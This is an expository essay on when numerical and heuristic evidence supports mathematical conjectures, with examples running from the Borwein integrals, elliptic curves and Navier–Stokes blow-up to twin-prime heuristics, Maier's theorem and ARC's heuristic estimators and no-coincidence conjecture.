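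Exhaustive computer checks of small networks found no exception to the bunkbed conjecture. Such checks cannot go very far, because there are about 12 million networks with 10 points but more than 10³⁸ with 20. In 2024 Lawrence Hollom refuted a variant of the conjecture in which a single connection can join three points at once. Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin then replaced each three-way connection with a large arrangement of ordinary lines that imitates it closely enough for the conjecture to still fail. Their paper, *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, gives a counterexample with 7,222 points and 14,442 lines.

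In that network the upstairs point is more likely to remain connected, by a margin smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Simulation would not have revealed this, because detecting a difference of size d between two probabilities by repeated coin flips takes on the order of 1/d² trials, in this case more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. A smaller counterexample may exist, since the construction was designed so that it could be proved to work, not to be small. Even so, a search of all small networks tested only networks with little room for the required structure, and a random sample of large ones would probably have missed it too.

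This failure, unlike those of the Pólya and Mertens conjectures, involves no slowly growing fluctuation that someone could have extrapolated. The useful warning was the refutation of Hollom's variant, a closely related statement. Anyone who still believed the original conjecture then needed a reason why ordinary lines could not imitate three-way connections.

### When many digits agree

Numerical evidence can also consist of a single number that agrees with a formula to many decimal places. David and Jonathan Borwein studied a sequence of integrals in 2001 that shows how such agreement can mislead. The sequence begins

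∫₀^∞ (sin x)/x dx = π/2.

The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to ∞ is π/2. It remains exactly π/2 if we multiply the integrand by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then also by sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on through the odd numbers up to 13. Adding the factor for 15 makes the integral smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so all eight integrals look identical when computed to ten decimal places.

The reason for the failure becomes clear if we translate the integral into a probability. Pick one random number between −1/3 and 1/3, another between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, with all values in each range equally likely. The integral equals π/2 times the probability that their sum lies between −1 and 1. Up to the factor for 13, the sum can't exceed

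1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 ≈ 0.955,

so the probability is exactly 1. Adding 1/15 raises the maximum to about 1.022. The sum can now leave the range, but only if all seven numbers are very close to their limits on the same side. This happens with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

If we also multiply every integrand by 2 cos x, the limit rises from 1 to 2 and the pattern lasts longer. The integral equals π/2 up to the factor for 111 and first differs from it at 113, by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. A check to 100 decimal places would not reveal the difference, but anyone who knew the translation into probability could predict it by adding fractions.

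Computers often use matching digits to find formulas. An integer relation algorithm, of which PSLQ is the best known, takes several numbers computed to high precision and looks for whole numbers, not all zero, that combine them into a total of 0. In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found in this way that

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)],

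where k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. With this formula one can compute a digit of π in base 16 without computing the digits before it. A short proof followed the numerical discovery.

We can roughly estimate how many digits such a match needs by counting the possible combinations. Suppose a search combines nine numbers, as this one did with π and eight related sums, and allows whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. There are nearly 800 billion combinations, so we should expect one of them to come within about 10⁻¹¹ of 0 by luck. Agreement to 11 digits would therefore be worthless as evidence. If the match persists to 50 digits, the probability that the other 39 or so digits agree by luck is around 10⁻³⁹.

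That calculation assumes that the errors in wrong formulas are random, but the Borwein integrals show that some errors are tiny for a systematic reason. Extra digits therefore rule out coincidence much better than they rule out a near-identity. Another example is the integral from 0 to infinity of cos(2x) × cos(x) × cos(x/2) × cos(x/3) and so on forever, which agrees with π/8 to within 10⁻⁴² but is not equal to it.

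Language models now propose closed forms, meaning exact expressions in familiar functions and constants, for numbers that mathematicians have only computed approximately. HorizonMath, a 2026 benchmark made up largely of unsolved problems, tests some of these proposals automatically by evaluating the formula and comparing the result with a high-precision reference value. A formula that passes remains a conjecture until someone proves it, because the test compares only finitely many digits. The match is weaker evidence if the model tried thousands of formulas against the same reference value or used a long decimal as a constant, since some of the agreement then comes from fitting the formula to that value. A better test would compute further digits after the model has given its final formula.

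### Elliptic curves

Computation has also led mathematicians to patterns that theory later confirmed, and some of the best examples involve elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation in x and y. Number theorists want to know which solutions are rational, meaning that x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. In two examples from He and colleagues, the equation y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two rational solutions, (0, 0) and (0, −1), while y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the infinite supply. It is 0 for the first curve and 1 for the second, and no known method is guaranteed to compute it for every curve.

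In the late 1950s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer began using the EDSAC 2 computer at Cambridge to look for the rank through an easier calculation. For each prime p, they counted the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation when only remainders after division by p matter, then added one for the point at infinity to get a total, Nₚ. This total is always near p, but a curve with many rational solutions should tend to have a somewhat larger Nₚ. They multiplied the ratios Nₚ/p for all primes up to a limit X and found that the product seemed to grow like a constant times (ln X)ʳ, where r is the rank.

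This growth is already faintly visible in the first 25 primes. From the counts that He and colleagues list, the product for primes below 100 is about 2.7 for the curve of rank 0 and about 32 for the curve of rank 1, compared with about 1.9 and 19 for primes up to 11. Individual ratios fluctuate so much that one would not guess a logarithm from these figures alone, so Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer needed a computer and curves whose ranks they knew.

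Their experiments led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which predicts that the rank of a curve equals the number of times its L-function, a function built from all the counts, vanishes at a particular point. In the 1980s Benedict Gross and Don Zagier, and then Victor Kolyvagin, proved the prediction for cases where the function vanishes there at most once, for a class of curves that later turned out to include every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. The data could not have proved this, but they showed mathematicians which two quantities to connect. Because these are different quantities and mathematicians can calculate both for a new curve, each new curve tests the conjecture more severely than one more even number tests Goldbach's conjecture.

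Elliptic curves also show how an unrepresentative search can mislead. Theorists had predicted that half of all curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, with so few of higher rank that the average is 1/2. In 2007 Baur Bektemirov, Barry Mazur, William Stein and Mark Watkins examined a database of more than 100 million curves, in a paper subtitled *Tension between data and conjecture*, and found an average well above 1/2 with no sign of a fall. In 2016 Jennifer Balakrishnan, Wei Ho and colleagues compiled a database ordered by the size of the coefficients and found that the average eventually begins to decrease. The earlier curves were all fairly small, and small curves have higher ranks than the theory predicts for curves overall, so adding more of them would have made the average more precise but no more representative.

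The same kind of database contained a pattern that specialists had missed for years. He and colleagues were applying machine learning to elliptic curves when they found what they call murmurations, after the shifting shapes of flocks of starlings. Number theorists usually fix one curve and add up its results over many primes. He and colleagues instead fixed a prime and averaged over many curves. The steps are:

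1. Take all the curves whose conductor, a measure of a curve's complexity, lies in some range, counting curves with identical results at every prime only once.
2. Separate those of even rank from those of odd rank.
3. For each prime p, compute p + 1 − Nₚ for every curve and take the average within each group.
4. Plot the two averages against p.

The average number of points oscillates with the prime for both odd-rank and even-rank curves, so which group has more points depends on the prime. One would expect the odd-rank curves to have more, since most of them have rank 1 and most even-rank curves have rank 0. For curves with larger conductors, the oscillations keep the same shape but stretch to larger primes in proportion.

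That last property makes chance an unlikely explanation, because a pattern found in one range of conductors predicts the pattern in another, and researchers could test the prediction on curves not used in the discovery. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for the corresponding pattern in modular forms, a family of functions closely related to elliptic curves, and He and colleagues cite many further theorems.

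They are cautious about how much credit machine learning deserves. Complex models could detect the oscillation, but their output mostly reflected the Mestre–Nagao sums, a known quantity that correlates with rank. The decisive choices were how to represent the curves and what to average. A model that predicts ranks accurately may have learned only what number theorists already know, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence of a new pattern.

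### Simulated fluids and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the Euler equations do the same for a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, also called a blow-up, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A computer cannot fully check even one case, because no simulation can follow a quantity to infinity. Researchers instead look for growth that fits the formula for a blow-up, and check that it persists on a finer grid.

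In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler flow in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The flow seemed to develop a singularity at the wall. The mathematician Diego Córdoba calls this "the first really serious claim of singularity" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Hou and Jiajie Chen proved in 2022 that a singularity does form with such a wall, so the simulation was right.

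Hou's next candidates for blow-up were away from any wall. In *Potentially singular behavior of the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2021), he simulated a viscous flow whose maximum vorticity, or local rate of spin, increased by a factor of 10⁷. The flow near the center kept almost the same shape as it shrank, and several quantities that must become infinite in a blow-up grew at rates consistent with one. When he changed the initial flow by about 1%, the vorticity still grew by a factor of more than three million.

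The candidate was still quite special. When Hou doubled a frequency in the initial flow and kept the viscosity low throughout, vorticity grew by a factor of only 2,078 in 300,000 time steps, compared with more than four million in the original run. The original run switched to a viscosity ten times higher after vorticity had grown by a factor of about 500. One can treat the state at the switch as a new starting point, but the run as a whole does not simulate a single fluid.

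One important test was inconclusive. In a blow-up without an outside force, the L³ norm, an overall measure of speed, must become infinite, but existing proofs allowed it to grow as slowly as a power of a triple logarithm. Hou noted that current computers could hardly detect such growth. In the simulation the norm rose and then fell slightly. Part of the fall was a numerical error, since the norm dropped each time the program rebuilt its grid, and dropped less on finer grids. About 83% of the norm came from regions far from the center, where the grid was coarse. As with the prime counts, the data could not distinguish a quantity that grows extremely slowly from one that stays bounded.

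Accounts differ on what experts concluded from all this. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", and that opinion began to shift after the 2013 simulation. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, recalls many specialists saying for years that blow-up was the more likely outcome. Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) reports that by September 2026 specialists widely expected blow-up to be possible even without an outside force.

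On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The paper describes a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, while the total energy remains finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra turned it into a Lean proof in another 17 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Its official statement allows a smooth force in a disproof, so OpenAI's result settles it. Three days later, the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled".

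The simulations had therefore pointed in the right direction, but the proof did not confirm any of them. Hou's flow starts with a strong swirl and has no outside force, whereas OpenAI's starts at rest and needs one. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had avoided computers while most of the field used them. Their strategy, as Tao explains it, starts with a smooth solution and repeatedly adds a small correction that varies over much shorter distances. Each correction makes the motion more singular near the blow-up time but changes the required force very little. Infinitely many corrections then produce an infinite speed, and the difficulty is to keep the total force smooth. Anyone who had judged the prospects for a proof only by the progress of simulations would have missed the research that led to it.

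Numerical work continued separately, and on 7 September Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues offered a candidate for an Euler blow-up with neither a wall nor a force. They had trained a neural network to satisfy the equations. Anima on AI's *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026) says that such networks often settle on a trivial solution, so the team added constraints to prevent this. They presented the result as evidence. Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but noted that its stability had not been rigorously proved and that a proof might require enormous effort.

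Turning a candidate of this kind into a proof takes two further steps. The first is to bound every rounding error. In interval arithmetic, a program stores 1/3 as a pair of bounds, such as 0.3333 and 0.3334, and calculates with both so that the true answer always lies between the resulting bounds. The second is to apply a theorem that guarantees an exact solution close to any approximate one whose error is small enough. Similarly, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.41 and 1.42, even though nobody has written down all its digits. Tristan Buckmaster described this approach to fluid equations in a July 2026 talk (abstract posted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

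In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used the numerical approach for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, a case the September proof had not covered. According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their proof starts from a computed flow that approximately repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof came with a Lean formalization, though Tao thought the written version still needed work.

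## Heuristic arguments from probability

We can sometimes use a heuristic argument to estimate where a counterexample would be, which we cannot do by checking cases. We calculate how many examples or counterexamples would occur by chance, and use the result as a prediction about a fixed object such as the set of primes. The primes are not random, but the prediction will still be good if the numbers involved are unrelated in the ways that matter for the count.

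### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Most number theorists believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. Gauss's estimate gives a number near t a 1 in ln t chance of being prime, or about 1 in 14 near a million. If knowing that x is prime told us nothing about x + 2, both would be prime with probability 1/ln²t. Adding up these chances from 2 to N gives

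∫₂ᴺ dt / ln²t,

which is roughly N/ln²N and grows without limit. The prediction is therefore that twin primes never run out.

The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses this example to show that a heuristic argument can assign probability 1 to a false conclusion. Brown, whose case for inductive methods rests partly on twin primes, argues from the apparent randomness of the gaps between primes and notes that the idea needs adjusting because even numbers are not prime. Only that adjustment separates his argument from the absurd one about primes that differ by 1, and we can calculate it for twin primes.

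Take the prime 2 first. Both x and x + 2 are odd half of the time, but two unrelated numbers would both be odd only a quarter of the time, so we multiply the estimate by 2. Next, x and x + 2 both escape division by 3 only if x leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. Two unrelated numbers would both escape 4/9 of the time, so we multiply by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the correction is

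(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

Multiplying the corrections for all primes gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.9375 × 0.972 × … ≈ 1.3203. Half of this number, 0.6602, is the twin prime constant. Pintz (2007) explains in *Cramér vs. Cramér* that Hardy and Littlewood had conjectured the same formula on a different basis.

| N | Pairs expected without the correction | Pairs expected with the correction | Actual pairs up to N |
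|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 35 | 46 | 35 |
| 10⁶ | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10⁹ | 2,594,294 | 3,425,308 | 3,424,506 |
| 10¹² | 1,416,743,457 | 1,870,559,867 | 1,870,585,220 |

For twin primes up to 1,000, the uncorrected formula gives the exact count and the corrected one is off by 11, so the evidence in that range favors the worse formula. By a million, the uncorrected formula is more than 20% too low. At 10¹², the corrected formula is off by about 25,000 out of 1.87 billion. If twin primes were chance events, we would expect an error of around the square root of the count, which is about 43,000. At 10¹⁶, the error is about 3.1 million and the square root of the count is 3.2 million.

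The same method predicts finer patterns. The formula in MathWorld's *k-Tuple Conjecture* predicts that pairs of primes 6 apart are twice as common as twin primes, because if 3 does not divide x, it doesn't divide x + 6 either. Below 100 there are 15 pairs of the first kind and 8 of the second. *Counting degrees of vertices in near Goldbach graphs* (2026) derives a version for Goldbach's conjecture, in which each odd prime p that divides an even number multiplies the expected number of ways to write that number as a sum of two primes by (p − 1)/(p − 2). So 90, which is divisible by 3 and 5, should have far more ways than the even numbers next to it. It has nine, while 88 and 92 have four each. Nicely's *New evidence for the infinitude of some prime constellations* presents computations that support similar predictions for other clusters of primes. These formulas could have failed any of these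 tests, whereas no numerical test can refute a conjecture that only claims there are infinitely many primes of some kind.

Proofs are far behind the heuristic predictions. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, and a collaboration that included Tao lowered this to 246 the next year. In September 2026 Weijie Su of OpenAI announced 186, using a version of GPT-6 Astra. Su said in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that these methods face a structural obstacle on the way to 2 that better calculation alone won't remove. Two months later, *The Hardy–Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* (Lee, 2026) derived the predicted frequency of prime pairs from a conjectured formula for averages of ratios of the zeta function. Number theorists had reached such formulas by a different heuristic route, partly by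 comparison with random matrices. Any evidence for Lee's assumption is now also evidence for the predicted number of twin primes.

### Expected counterexamples

Heuristics can also estimate how many counterexamples a conjecture should have. The search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture stopped at about 4 × 10¹⁸. For an even number near that size, the Hardy–Littlewood formula predicts at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to write it as a sum of two primes. If these ways behaved like independent chances, the probability that a given number had none would be about e to the power −1.4 × 10¹⁵, a decimal with more than 600 trillion zeros after the point. The sum of these probabilities over all larger even numbers is still close to zero. On this model, any counterexample should be small enough for the search to have found it, which is the best available reason for choosing the bottom row of the earlier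 table on Goldbach's conjecture.

Nobody should be as confident in Goldbach's conjecture as the probabilistic calculation implies. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty due to chance, which such a calculation measures, from the possibility that someone will notice a relation the calculation ignored. Nearly all the remaining doubt about the conjecture comes from that possibility, which can't be quantified with the model.

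Equations in whole numbers show how the same calculation can succeed in one case and fail in another. Euler conjectured that no fourth power is a sum of three smaller ones, so that x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If w is around N, there are roughly N³ choices of x, y and z, and about one number in N³ of that size is a fourth power. We should therefore expect a similar number of solutions each time N doubles, and infinitely many altogether. Early searches found none. Noam Elkies proved in 1988 that there are infinitely many, and the smallest is

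95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

For x³ + y³ = z³, there are about N² choices of x and y up to N, and about one in N² numbers of size N³ is a cube, so the calculation again predicts infinitely many solutions. By Fermat's Last Theorem, there are none. The calculation fails because it treats the possible solutions as independent trials. Dividing the equation by z³ gives an elliptic curve, and rational points on an elliptic curve can be combined to produce others. This curve has rank 0, so it has only a few rational points.

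### A conjecture about harmonic numbers

The harmonic number Hₘ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski proposed a way to recognize primes from these sums. To test n, one writes Hₙ₋₂ as a fraction in lowest terms, subtracts the denominator from the numerator, and checks whether n divides the difference. For n = 7 the fraction is 137/60, and the difference, 77, is divisible by 7. Every odd prime passes this test. In the entry for sequence A309391 of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, they conjectured that no composite number does.

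To see how a composite number could pass, let n = p², where p is a prime above 3. Below, a fraction counts as divisible by a number if that number divides the fraction's numerator in lowest terms.

1. The number p² passes if Hₙ₋₂ − 1 is divisible by p². Because 1/(p² − 1) behaves like −1 when only remainders modulo p² matter, this is the same as asking whether Hₙ₋₁ is divisible by p².
2. Pair each term 1/k in Hₙ₋₁, where p does not divide k, with 1/(p² − k). Each pair adds up to p²/[k(p² − k)], which is divisible by p², so we can ignore all of these terms.
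3. The remaining terms are 1/p, 1/2p and so on up to 1/((p − 1)p), and they add up to Hₚ₋₁/p. So p² passes exactly when Hₚ₋₁ is divisible by p³.

Joseph Wolstenholme proved in 1862 that the numerator of the harmonic number Hₚ₋₁ is divisible by p² for every prime p above 3. For example, H₄ is 25/12 and H₆ is 49/20. Nobody knows a reason why a third factor of p should be present or absent. Once the numerator is divided by p², the result has p possible remainders on division by p, and only a remainder of 0 gives the third factor. If we treat the remainders as equally likely, the heuristic chance of a third factor is 1/p. Primes for which it occurs are called Wolstenholme primes.

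For the primes p from 5 to 10,000, the chances 1/p add up to about 1.65, and the probability that none is a Wolstenholme prime is about 18%. That is also the probability that their squares, which are all below 10⁸, include no counterexamples. Finding none there would have been no reason to believe the conjecture, because the sum of 1/p over all primes is infinite and the heuristic therefore predicts infinitely many counterexamples. The first comes from p = 16,843, whose square is 283,686,649. The only other known Wolstenholme prime is 2,124,679. The heuristic predicts about 2.5 below a billion, which is consistent with finding two.

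A search would expose the error slowly. The chance that no square of a prime fails among numbers of up to d digits is about 1.46/d. Extending the search from 8 digits to 16 makes the range a hundred million times longer but lowers the chance only from 18% to 9%. For Goldbach's conjecture, the corresponding chance would drop sharply within the first few digits.

Mathematicians had known the prime 16,843 since the 1960s, so a reader with pencil and paper could have refuted the conjecture as soon as it appeared. But it stayed open until 2026, when Claude produced a Lean-verified disproof for about $26. The conjecture is one of several hundred from the encyclopedia that Adamczewski (2026) gave to language models in *OEIS OPEN*.

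### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In the 1930s Harald Cramér turned reasoning of this kind into a general model of the primes. In his model, each number n above 2 is included in a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Any property that the random set almost certainly has is then a prediction about the primes. Soundararajan (2006) traces the idea back to Gauss, who divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and counted how many blocks contained no primes, one prime and so on.

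The model underestimates the number of twin primes, and its random set, unlike the primes, contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers. But Pintz writes that before 1985 mathematicians generally believed it gave correct answers to larger-scale questions, such as how many primes an interval contains. For an interval of length y starting at x, it predicts about y/ln x primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to 0 as long as y grows faster than (ln x)². Near 10¹⁸, for example, an interval of length (ln x)³ covers about 71,000 numbers and should contain about 1,718 primes.

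Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false for intervals whose length is any fixed power of ln x. No matter how far out we go, some of these intervals have too many primes and others too few, by percentages that do not shrink to 0. For length (ln x)³, his method gives intervals with about 0.5% too many primes.

Cramér's model wrongly assumes that whether one number is prime has no bearing on whether its neighbors are. Every prime above 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. The five numbers from 30k + 2 to 30k + 6 therefore never include a prime once k is at least 1. Three of the seven numbers from 30k + 7 to 30k + 13 can be prime, compared with an average of 1.9 for seven consecutive numbers. Cramér's random set lacks this pattern because it spreads evenly over all remainders.

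This unevenness weakens in longer intervals, but Maier showed that it need not average out. He replaced 30 by P, the product of all primes up to some limit z, and looked at intervals of length y that begin just after a multiple of P. The places left for primes in such an interval correspond to the numbers up to y with no prime factor up to z. If y is a fixed power of z, the number of these places differs from the average by a fixed percentage, which may be positive or negative depending on the power. Across many multiples of P, primes are spread evenly over the permitted places, so these intervals contain too many or too few primes on average. At least one of them must be off by at least that percentage.

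Such intervals are rare. Atle Selberg had shown that the Riemann hypothesis implies Cramér's prediction for almost all intervals, and since November 2026 that conclusion has not depended on an unproved assumption. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) describes random models, including one by Andrew Granville, that take small primes into account and reproduce Maier's irregularities. These models came after the failure was found, and nobody had used the earlier model's success in other tests to predict where it would fail.

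Granville's correction changes the predicted size of the largest gaps between primes. Cramér's model suggests that the record gaps near p should be about ln²p. Granville proposed that gaps at least 1.12 times as large, or arbitrarily close to that, occur infinitely often. Kourbatov (2013), in *Maximal gaps between prime k-tuples*, noted that no known record gap exceeded even ln²p. The gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371 comes closest among the familiar records, at 92% of ln²p. The tables alone would give no reason to abandon Cramér's constant, but the argument for it uses an assumption that Maier has shown to be wrong.

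The independence assumption fails in another way. In *Primes in Short Intervals*, Montgomery and Soundararajan (2004) give evidence that the number of primes varies less from one interval to the next than Cramér's model predicts. For intervals of length √N among numbers up to N, they expect about half the model's variance. The dependence between any two primes is slight, but an interval contains so many pairs that the effects add up.

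### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood made two conjectures about primes in the same 1923 paper, and mathematicians took half a century to notice that they conflict. One of these, the k-tuple conjecture, extends the twin prime formula to any pattern of positions. The pattern x, x + 2, x + 4 consists of primes only at 3, 5, 7, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. If no prime rules out a pattern in this way, the conjecture predicts that it occurs infinitely often, with a frequency given by the same kind of correction at each prime as in the twin prime formula.

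Their other conjecture was that no interval of y consecutive numbers beyond the start contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. This seems obvious from the tables, since there are 25 primes up to 100 and primes become rarer after that. Scientific American's *2 Plausible Things That Cannot Both Be True* describes how hard it is to believe that primes could cluster densely enough later to make up for this start.

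Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards showed in work published in 1974 that, if the k-tuple conjecture is true, some intervals of length y contain more primes than there are up to y. The idea is easier to see if we allow negative primes. There are 15 primes up to 50, so the range from −50 to 50 contains 30 numbers that are prime apart from their sign, compared with 25 primes from 1 to 100. An interval centered on 0 includes the small numbers, where primes are densest, twice. Hensley and Richards used such intervals to build patterns that are not ruled out by divisibility by any prime but contain more positions than there are primes up to y. The k-tuple conjecture implies that each whole pattern occurs infinitely often among the positive primes.

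Later searches found a pattern of 447 positions in an interval of 3,159 numbers, although only 446 primes lie between 1 and 3,159. Under the k-tuple conjecture, the pattern first occurs among the primes beyond 10¹⁷⁴. No table of primes will ever reach that far, so the conjecture about intervals could pass every test anyone can run.

Number theorists generally keep the k-tuple conjecture and give up the conjecture that conflicts with it. According to Oliveira e Silva's *Admissible prime constellations*, Hardy and Littlewood had based the rejected conjecture on empirical evidence. It did not depend on an independence assumption, and it treated the average thinning of the primes as a limit on every interval. The k-tuple conjecture does assume independence, but only after correcting for divisibility by each prime. For the rejected conjecture to be true, some unknown relation would have to violate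 that assumption by preventing 447 permitted positions from all being prime at the same time.

### Rules for heuristic arguments

All of these arguments depended on someone judging which relations to include. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, asked whether that judgment could follow exact rules, as proof checking does. They started from a rule they call the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but don't know how they are related, we multiply the estimates to get the probability of both, and we revise the answer if someone points out a relation. Tao had stated essentially the same rule in 2012.

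They think the rule covers a lot of mathematics. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking this estimate too seriously, because without exact rules nobody knows how often equally convincing arguments exist for false statements.

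A heuristic estimator, in their definition, is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker stays silent until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always returns something, and a further argument can change it. They want it to meet six conditions:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
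- Once it has received a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, no other argument can push its estimate of X below 0.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument suggests a relation between X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six. They propose practicing by estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1. Such a circuit combines input bits through simple gates such as AND and OR. The easiest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. On a small example with three input bits it gives 30/64, but the right answer is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate method tracks the relations specified in the arguments, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above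 1.

Freedom to choose the relations is also dangerous. If someone may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, they could support almost any conclusion by choosing the property well. Even arguments chosen honestly can make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each either 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, our best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 moves the guess to 1, which is further from the true sum if B and C are both −1. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who selects arguments to mislead an estimator will usually succeed.

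Logical induction does not solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would learn to rely on heuristic arguments after they had made good predictions, but would not identify a new one as good when it first appeared. A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind were usually too low, it should already have raised them.

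### The no-coincidence conjecture

The presumption of independence is reasonable only if the relations that matter can be found and pointed out. Timothy Gowers proposed a principle of this sort, that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, he would expect an explanation, though possibly not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

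The circuits are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and each maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, and the probability of none is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

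The conjecture is that some program V, running in polynomial time, accepts or rejects a circuit together with a hint, such that

1. for every circuit with the property, some hint of polynomial length makes V accept, and
2. for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

A hint is meant to identify the structure that explains the coincidence. It need not be a proof, since V may also accept a few circuits that lack the property. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

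An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC abandoned it partly because V could pass without any explanation, by trying a few random inputs and accepting if they all gave 1.

Jacob Hilton, replying to comments on the conjecture, judges whether an unlikely event needs an explanation by comparing its improbability with the number of events that could be described equally briefly. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each had a 1% chance, about ten would happen, and none of them would need an explanation. Anyone who searches many formulas or sequences for a striking pattern has to allow for the number of possibilities in the same way.

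Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for neural networks and leaves open whether it is true. ARC says it studies the conjecture because it hopes to estimate how often a trained neural network would behave dangerously without waiting for examples.

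ARC has made more progress on estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents its method for estimating the average output of random neural networks of a standard type, which is more efficient than running them on random inputs. The paper lists very deep, narrow, and trained networks among the open problems.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the approach by estimating the average of the +1s and −1s in Pólya's running total, for the numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 numbers has 520 with the value +1 and 480 with the value −1, for a sum of 40. Someone who generalizes from the sample estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. Someone who presumes independence takes the values she hasn't computed to sum to 0, so she estimates 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. She is much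 closer, since the usual size of Pólya's total puts the true average within a few hundred-thousandths of 0. But she would miss an unknown relation that made +1 more common, which the sample might have revealed.

ARC responds to that risk by claiming that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one explains the failure. The failures above fit this claim, because small primes explain Maier's intervals and the structure of elliptic curves explains the missing solutions in cubes. But these examples support the claim less than they seem to, because we know about the failures from proofs, and a proof often supplies the reason. We might never notice a failure that had no reason. ARC also admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which hidden structure has to be found and given to an estimator.

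## Analogy as evidence, and the case of the Riemann hypothesis

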